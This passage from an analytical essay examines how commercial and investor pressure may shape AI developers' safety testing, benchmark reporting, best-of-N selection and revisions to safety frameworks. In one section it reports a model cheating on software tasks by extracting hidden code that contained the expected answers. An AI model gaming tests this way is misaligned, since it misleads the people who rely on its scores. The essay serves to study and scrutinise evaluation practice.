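A small change to the uniform example shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone knows that the company ran the test, but a fifth of investors are trusting and treat silence as average news, worth 0.5. The others correctly value a silent company at T/2. If the share price is a weighted average of these views, the threshold solves T = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × T/2, which gives about 0.17. If half of investors are trusting, the threshold rises to about 0.33, higher than in Dye's model with p at 0.9 and no trusting investors.

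Professional investors may be more suspicious than people in an experiment. In a stock market, a few of them can also bet against a company they think is hiding something, which pushes its price down. It is much harder to bet against a private company such as OpenAI. Outsiders also seldom find out what an AI developer left out of a system card, so they get little of the feedback that would make them more sceptical.

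### What managers do with bad news

Researchers can't directly see what managers keep to themselves, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for signs of it in share prices. If managers release good news at once but hold back bad news until there is too much to hide, the bad news comes out in larger amounts. Share prices should then fall more on bad news than they rise on good news. The three researchers found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The evidence is indirect, though, because investors might simply react more strongly to bad news.

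Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) write in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* that other studies disagreed about whether managers tend to disclose or withhold bad news. They treated bets against a company's shares that other factors didn't explain as a sign that its managers had bad news. Companies with more of these bets disclosed less bad news, which supports the view that managers withhold it.

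*How Often Do Managers Withhold Information* fits a model with an uncertain supply of information, like Dye's, to managers' annual earnings forecasts. It estimates that something other than strategy kept managers from disclosing 35% of the time. When managers did have information, they withheld it 17% of the time, and 24% of silent managers were withholding information. With p at 0.65, the formula above predicts that informed companies withhold 37% of the time and that 41% of silent companies are hiding a result. Managers seem to withhold information about half as often as the simple model predicts, at least for earnings forecasts.

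Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for disclosing late. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) illustrates the risk of concealment with GlaxoSmithKline, which hid two internal studies of its diabetes drug Avandia. When outside researchers published their own analysis in 2007, prescriptions and the share price fell sharply.

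If a company would face such losses for hiding bad news, investors can reasonably take its silence as a good sign. But a legal duty to disclose doesn't remove the temptation to stay silent. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models companies that have this duty and still weigh the penalty for silence against the gain. For AI companies, the chance of getting caught may be small. Independent researchers can study a drug's effects in thousands of patients, but they often can't test an AI model that the developer keeps for its own use.

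*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) found that managers try to avoid setting disclosure precedents that will be difficult to maintain. If an AI developer publishes a safety test result for one model, people will expect the same test for the next, and leaving it out would look bad. A cautious manager might therefore withhold even a good first result.

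### Looking good this quarter

The models so far take the result as given. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) shows how concern for the current share price can change what a company does before it reports anything. In his model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings later, and investors can't see them doing it. The managers inflate earnings even though investors expect some inflation, allow for it, and so aren't fooled on average.

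Suppose every AI developer can add 5 points to its coding score by spending a month training on problems that resemble the test, and that this does nothing for customers. Investors expect developers to do this, so they subtract 5 points from every score. If a developer skips the extra training and reports its true score of 70, investors treat it as a 65. So every developer does the training, none of them looks any better, and they all lose a month that they could have spent on something useful, such as safety testing.

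Graham and colleagues surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they sacrificed long-term value to smooth earnings, and most said they would avoid starting a profitable project if it meant missing the earnings that analysts expected that quarter. They preferred such sacrifices to adjusting the accounts within the rules. The survey came soon after the Enron accounting scandal, which may have made accounting tricks look especially risky. If managers at AI companies are similar, they would be more likely to cut a test short than to misreport its result.

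Paying managers over a longer period might make them more forthcoming with bad news. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* argues that it does so by aligning their interests with those of shareholders.

Stein's model fits AI developers loosely. In the model, investors can roughly predict how much managers will inflate earnings. AI companies change their tests so often that investors have little basis for predicting how much the results are inflated. The model also assumes that managers care about the current share price. Anthropic's founders may care about it somewhat less, since shareholders can't vote them out.

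### Effort goes where people can see it

A company can neglect safety testing without hiding anything. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employee who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. Stronger rewards for the measured task draw effort away from the other. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do better by paying a flat salary.

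Investors can see a coding score, but they can't easily see how hard a developer looked for dangerous behaviour. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports give little information about the testers' access and resources. A manager who moves ten engineers from safety testing to coding might therefore raise a widely read score while weakening work that almost nobody outside the company can judge. The company could then report every result truthfully in its system card and still have few bad ones to report, because it had not looked very hard for them.

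Publishing a safety score doesn't necessarily solve this. If investors rewarded companies whose models refuse more harmful requests on a standard test, developers would work on that test, perhaps at the expense of dangers that are harder to score. The problem is smaller where the same work serves both commercial and safety purposes. Engineers who learn how to get the most from a model in a hacking test may improve both a security product and the safety evaluation. Holmström and Milgrom's warning applies more to work with no commercial use, such as checking whether a model hides its objectives, although a customer who plans to leave the model running unsupervised might pay for that too.

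## Choosing which tests to run and under what conditions

Before a developer has any results, it decides which dangers to test for, how long the testers get, which version of the model they test and whose questions they use. Each decision can change a score substantially without anyone misreporting anything. Most also have ordinary practical reasons, so a financial motive is hard to spot.

### Whether to test at all

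A developer that doesn't test for a danger has no bad result to hide. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said it would address the danger through its usage rules and by monitoring for misuse after release. Dropping the category saved work and removed a possible obstacle to a launch. But tests before release may not predict well whether a model can swing an election, so a company with no investors might have made the same choice.

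DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Its owner was still its only funder at the time, so pressure from outside investors probably doesn't explain the omission.

Sometimes nobody has thought of the right test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discloses that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

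### How long the testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, but testers had only days with o3, a more capable model that OpenAI was about to release. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models (train them further) on dangerous tasks for some misuse tests, but had done so only with older, weaker models.

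Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person familiar with the o3 tests as saying that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly "when [the technology] was less important". It also reports that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and could work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. His claim is plausible for known dangers, because a program can put the same 500 questions to a new model overnight, but less convincing for dangers nobody has seen before, since people have to notice them first.

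The sources blamed competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. This is at most indirect evidence of capital market pressure, because a developer that falls behind may lose customers as well as investors.

Some testers had more than a few days, including METR, which spent about three weeks on o3 and the smaller o4-mini. METR still described the time as short, used only simple scaffolding and expected more elicitation to raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI concluded in the system card that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three areas its framework tracked.

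The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect published testing times and spot-checked the results. The list covers only outside testers, and only cases where someone disclosed a figure. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Release | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
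| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The times don't shrink steadily, since METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5. But all of them are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most such evaluations.

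More recent evidence suggests that testers still have little time. In July 2026, some said they were getting far less than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was enough only for its lightest round of tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card. Anthropic also raised money in the month it released the model, but developers release models so often that many launches fall near a funding round by chance.

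Outside testers given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding to suit the model or repeat tests that failed, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Longer access takes more supervision and may delay the release. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost the company about $65 million at its third-quarter rate. One way to avoid the delay is to start testing earlier. OpenAI has said it will let outside groups test models during training, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company has set no terms.

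### More effort for coding than for hacking

More elicitation gives the developer a better capability score for the launch post, but on a safety evaluation it raises the measured danger, which may mean expensive safeguards or a later release. A developer therefore has a financial reason to work hard on elicitation for capability evaluations and stop early on safety evaluations.

Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 coding tasks and 60 of 100 hacking tasks with the best possible elicitation. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model solves 50 of the hacking tasks. Engineers spend six weeks improving the prompts and tools for the coding test and reach 55. The hacking team gets one week and reaches 35. The company truthfully publishes both scores and releases the model without the stronger safeguards. With six weeks, the hacking team might also have reached 55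 and crossed the threshold.

Bowen and colleagues recommend treating danger scores as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. In the example, one week's work drew out 35/60, or 58%, of the model's hacking ability. A measured score of about 29 would then suggest a true score of 50, so the company should act at 29. A real company doesn't know the model's full ability, so it has to guess the margin, and a company in a hurry might guess a small one.

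A developer that sells to security teams can also have the opposite incentive. OpenAI kept testing Astra until it reached the conclusion that would cost the company more.

Test results also depend on what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a person would need for the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider either number reliable, but a tester who had not fixed the rule in advance could have picked the more convenient one.

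### Before or after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block such requests. Testing a model without these safeguards shows what it can do, while testing it with them shows what an ordinary user, or an attacker trying to bypass them, can get it to do.

Bowen and colleagues used four models from 2024 to show why either test alone is misleading. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were harmless enough that the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe.

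| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge scores or the refusals alone would mislead a reader about how dangerous the models are. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o helped far more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 refused at similar rates, but an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would have a much more knowledgeable assistant. The figures are rough, because the researchers tested only 39 requests and had only the public versions of the models.

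In a March 2025 comparison of company reports, few covered both what a model could do when it rarely refused requests and how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI covered both in detail for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous knowledge but didn't report how well its safeguards worked. Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5, even though it let customers fine-tune the model on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta wrote one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers for Llama 3.1, without making clear which version it had tested.

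A company could test only whether its model can do serious harm, or only whether it reliably refuses to, depending on which made the model look safer. But there are more innocent reasons to run only one of these tests. Some people think a company needs only one good argument for safety, and either result could provide it. A company might also avoid making a version without safeguards because someone could steal it.

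OpenAI seems to have moved towards testing models both with and without safeguards. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers of hacking and biological dangers had used both kinds. METR also received both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers may also get a checkpoint, a version saved before training has finished. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice in the Financial Times report, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders can't compare the two to check whether this is true. Testing the public version also doesn't show how safe a model is when it is used inside the company. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies often haven't put safeguards on the models they use internally.

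### Who pays for the questions

Hard tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one hacking test would require him to buy unpublished security flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Forty of them would cost $2 million to $4 million. AI developers can afford such tests more easily than most research groups, so they sometimes pay for the tests that measure their own models.

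The best-known example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Leading models at that point scored less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed the funding around the same time. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after a contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role (Fortune, 2025). He wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement and that the institute should have negotiated harder.

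Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was keeping back for independent tests. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

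According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The 50 held-back problems weren't ready. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told readers he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025. The released o3 scored about 10%. On a set of 300 problems, that is about 30 correct answers, compared with 75 for a score of 25%.

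The gap has several innocent explanations. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in December that the score above 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings, and OpenAI's published results also included a lower score in line with Epoch AI's. The released o3 was a different version, which OpenAI said it had "tuned for speed". The questions may also have differed, since the private set of 290 problems described by Our World in Data dates from February 2025.

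The gap is also poor evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. If it had, the released version would probably have done well too. But OpenAI could see the solutions to most of the problems, so the lower score doesn't rule out some advantage. Even without training on the answers, a company that owns a test can use it during development to see which methods raise the score, while its rivals can't.

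Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because Epoch AI was free to publish a much lower score for its own sponsor's model, and did. But the case does show that a sponsor can keep its role secret until it has a good result to announce. Nobody has shown that investors influenced the contract or OpenAI's choice of headline score.

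The scores matter much less than they did. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Someone will still have to pay for the next hard test, and people reading its results will need to know who owns the questions.

### What outsiders can check

A good report lets readers check some of these choices. In its notes on DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR says it spent about one working day on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier ones, and gives the limit on how much text each run could use. Readers can therefore treat the scores as low estimates. If a developer published the same details for its coding and hacking tests, readers could also see whether it had tried equally hard on both.

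Outsiders can't see which tests a company considered and dropped, or why a team stopped testing when it did. Internal emails and budgets might show both, but companies rarely publish them.

Checking which version the testers used would be easier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The fingerprint would change if the company altered the model, so the auditor could confirm that the version in use was the one on file, but not how thoroughly it had been tested.

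## Reporting the best of many results and changing the pass mark

A developer can make its existing scores look better without altering them. If it tested several versions of a model, it can publish only the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. It can also change the score that counts as a pass. Researchers have measured best-of-N selection on a popular leaderboard. Changed pass marks are harder to judge, but companies publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare the old rules with the new ones.

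### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would average 70 on a coding test over many runs. Scores vary slightly from run to run because the model doesn't answer the same way every time. Say the standard deviation is 2 points, so about two-thirds of scores land between 68 and 72. If the developer runs each version once and publishes the highest score, that score will typically be about 73, although every version's true average is 70.

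If the N scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest score is

μ + σ × m(N), where m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a score falls below x. The formula has N in front because any of the N scores could be the highest, and it raises Φ(x) to the power N − 1 because the other N − 1 scores must all fall below that one.

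| Versions tested (N) | m(N) | Expected published score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0 |

The first few extra versions help the most. Going from 10 versions to 100 adds only about one more standard deviation.

Real versions differ in quality, and a developer can reasonably release the best one. The published score is too high because the developer used the same run to choose the winner and to measure it. Testing the chosen version again on new questions would remove the bias from picking a lucky score and keep any real improvement.

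### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The operators turn these "battles" into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

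*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the Arena using data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the operators let some companies test many unreleased models at once, under code names, and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 of these private models on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. The researchers identified the models by asking each one which company had made it, so some attributions may be wrong. They collected data on private models for only three months, which happened to include the run-up to Meta's launch.

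The paper's summary of findings reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but its main text reports about 50 points from 20 versions. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum. By the formula above, the 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points between versions, and the 50-point gain requires 27.

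The researchers also ran a live experiment in which they submitted the same model twice without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these were the usual 95% margins. Two identical models would then score at least 17 points apart about one time in four.

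They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If that gap is typical, the standard deviation between versions is about 34 points, much closer to the smaller of the simulated figures. However, a single pair is very weak evidence.

If 27 identical versions differed in score only by luck, with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best would score about 22 points above the average. If the versions also differed in true quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would score about 46 points above the average. Roughly three-quarters of that gain would be real, meaning that Arena voters would keep preferring that version, though it might be no better at anything else.

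Private testing also gives a company data to train on. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts with one test version and 19.4% with three. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had received less than a third between them. The researchers also trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on Arena-style questions, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

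Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this, and wrote that they started the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models. Their co-authors came from universities and a non-profit institute. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the paper's harsher judgements, such as its claim that companies willingly took part in the "gamification" of scores. That interest matters less for the live experiment, because another developer could repeat it.

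The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained errors and that they had published information about tests of unreleased models since March 2024. They argued that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models, and that it makes no sense to show scores for models the public can't use. New votes after a release also reduce the effect of luck on the winner's score. But the operators could have published the number of versions each company tried without revealing any private scores. Singh and colleagues wanted them to go further and publish every score, and to cap private versions at, say, three per company.

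The Arena started as an academic project, but a month after the paper came out, its operators raised $100 million for it as a company. It now has its own investors, and it needs the developers it ranks to keep submitting models.

### The Llama 4 that Meta didn't release

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public couldn't download that version, and when Arena's operators tested the released one, it ranked around 32nd.

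The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said they would update their rules to make results fair and reproducible. According to Meta's reading of the old policy, nobody had broken an explicit rule, but a customer who chose Maverick for its ranking got a different model from the one that voters had ranked.

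Branford and Kraft quote a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is best-of-N selection applied separately to each test. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 and 80. Each averages 70, but a table with the best score for each test shows 80 and 80, which neither version achieved.

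LeCun had left Meta and was starting his own AI company by then, so he may have had little reason to protect Meta's reputation. His account matches what happened on the Arena, but it doesn't show that investors were the cause. Meta pays for its AI mainly from advertising, and it wanted developers to adopt Llama and researchers to join the company. But it had also told shareholders in January 2025 that it would spend up to $65 billion on data centres and other investment that year, so it had reason to show them a model near the top of a ranking.

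### Repeating a safety test until the model passes

A developer that wants a model to look safe would publish the lowest danger score instead of the highest capability score. By the same arithmetic, if it tests ten equally dangerous versions, the lowest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true one.

Many safety tests end in a pass or a fail. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one run, because the test contains only a few tasks or the model sometimes refuses by chance. The chance that it fails five independent runs in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a developer that runs the test five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can report without the failures.

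A reader who doesn't know that a reported pass was the best of five runs will trust it too much. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of runs, a dangerous model passes 30%, and the reader starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be either. One pass in a single planned run raises the probability that the model is safe to 76%. Learning only that it passed at least once in five independent runs raises that probability to 55%.

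Repeated testing is often legitimate. A developer that finds a fault, fixes it and tests again has made the model safer, and the first result should not count against the final version. But retesting after a small change to the training also gives the model another chance to pass by luck. To address this, the developer can reserve some test questions for the final version and report how many rounds of testing came before it.

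Counting the best of many attempts can also be useful in a safety test. If a model breaks into a system in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting in at least once. The tester should therefore let the model try repeatedly and count any success. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had not included repeated attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated the model.

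There is much less evidence that companies pick favourable safety runs than that they pick favourable leaderboard results. Outsiders could collect evidence from the Arena, but developers run their repeated safety tests on their own computers.

### Changing the rule

In medical research, outcome switching means reporting a different main measure from the one the trial's sponsor set in advance. An AI developer does something similar when it changes the threshold in its safety framework. It can also keep the threshold but reduce what it must do once a model crosses it.

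Anthropic's changes to its safety framework are fairly easy to follow, because the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) ends with a list of changes since 2023 and the reasons for them. The table lists some of these alongside changes by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of stricter safeguards, which it first used in May 2025.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Around the same time |
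|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Test every three months, using tests specified in advance | Test every six months and argue that the model is well short of the threshold | The latest tests had finished three days late |
| March 2025, Anthropic | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | No such deadline | A $3.5 billion funding round; first use of ASL-3 seven weeks later |
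| April 2025, OpenAI | Track mass manipulation as a severe risk | Handle it through usage rules and monitoring | A $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier; release of o3 the next day |
| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state | First use of ASL-3 eight days later |
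| September 2025, Google DeepMind | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A threshold for it | Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking a similar danger |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Don't train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | No unconditional promise to hold back | A funding round at $380 billion |

The October 2024 changes are mostly easy to defend. Anthropic wrote that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well, and a three-day delay is too small to be worth hiding. It dropped the tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are sensible, but a company that only has to make a convincing argument has much more room to decide that it has passed than one that could publicly fail a test it set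 in advance.

The same update changed the rule for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Previously, a model that reached the threshold for these abilities automatically required stricter safeguards. Under the new rule, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought that these abilities, at the original threshold, called for ASL-3.

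The May 2025 change looks worse. Anthropic narrowed the list of people its security had to stop just before it had to meet the standard, when it must have had a good idea whether it could meet the old version. It explained that an attacker was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public model than by stealing a copy, and that few employees could steal one. This may be right, but it would have been just as right six months earlier, when nobody could have suspected Anthropic of lowering the standard so that a model could pass.

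The timing of OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also awkward, but there was no known failing result for it to avoid. In February, OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 only "medium" for persuasion, which wasn't high enough to block a release. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

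Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold because it thought models might become able to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It does not need to raise money from outside investors, and it tightened its rule where OpenAI had loosened one. One change by each company is not enough to conclude much.

### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Until 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). It would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

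Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will still delay a highly capable model in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. A company in a close race will rarely have either kind of evidence.

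Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It rejected defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

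According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is unusually direct evidence that commercial conditions affected a safety rule. But competition isn't the same as pressure from investors, and a company could worry about rivals because it thinks they are less careful. Anthropic makes that argument in the policy, warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if the careful ones stopped.

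Critics were not persuaded. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. One critic, commenting on *responsible scaling policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could have made its promise depend on other companies from the start, if that was what it meant. Calling the policy a "living document" is a weak reply. Readers expected Anthropic to revise its tests and safeguards, but a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive.

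The timing leaves Anthropic's motive unclear. Two weeks before the change, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. The old policy was therefore becoming more likely to burden the company. Yet Anthropic announced the change openly and added new duties, including regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them.

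### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed twice more in the next five months. Part of the threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, which the company described in version 3.0 as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. The difference is large because doubling the amount of research work usually produces less than double the progress.

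In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Twice that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

On 8 July, Anthropic settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress without AI's help would have slowed to a threefold gain, and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace is the same as before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the threshold should capture the start of a runaway process, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress. The pace must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

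Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section near the front on this change and on a revised threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in the private version that a factor above 2 was plausible, although its central estimate was slightly below 2.

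METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the private version of the report. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision, had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated that figures in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The exact wording of the definition matters when a result is this close to the threshold, and a company that wanted to stay below it would have had good reason to tighten the definition in July.

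Anthropic's next actions fit that suspicion poorly. In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, it said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, the day it set the price range for its shares, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

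Securities law may have encouraged the disclosure. Investors may also have welcomed it, because AI that speeds up research is central to Anthropic's business plan. The consequences of crossing the threshold have also been much milder since February. Crossing it now requires better records of AI development, more security research and closer checks on the models' behaviour, but doesn't automatically require a pause. Anthropic could keep the threshold strict and admit crossing it because it had already weakened the consequences.

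### What would mark a change as opportunistic

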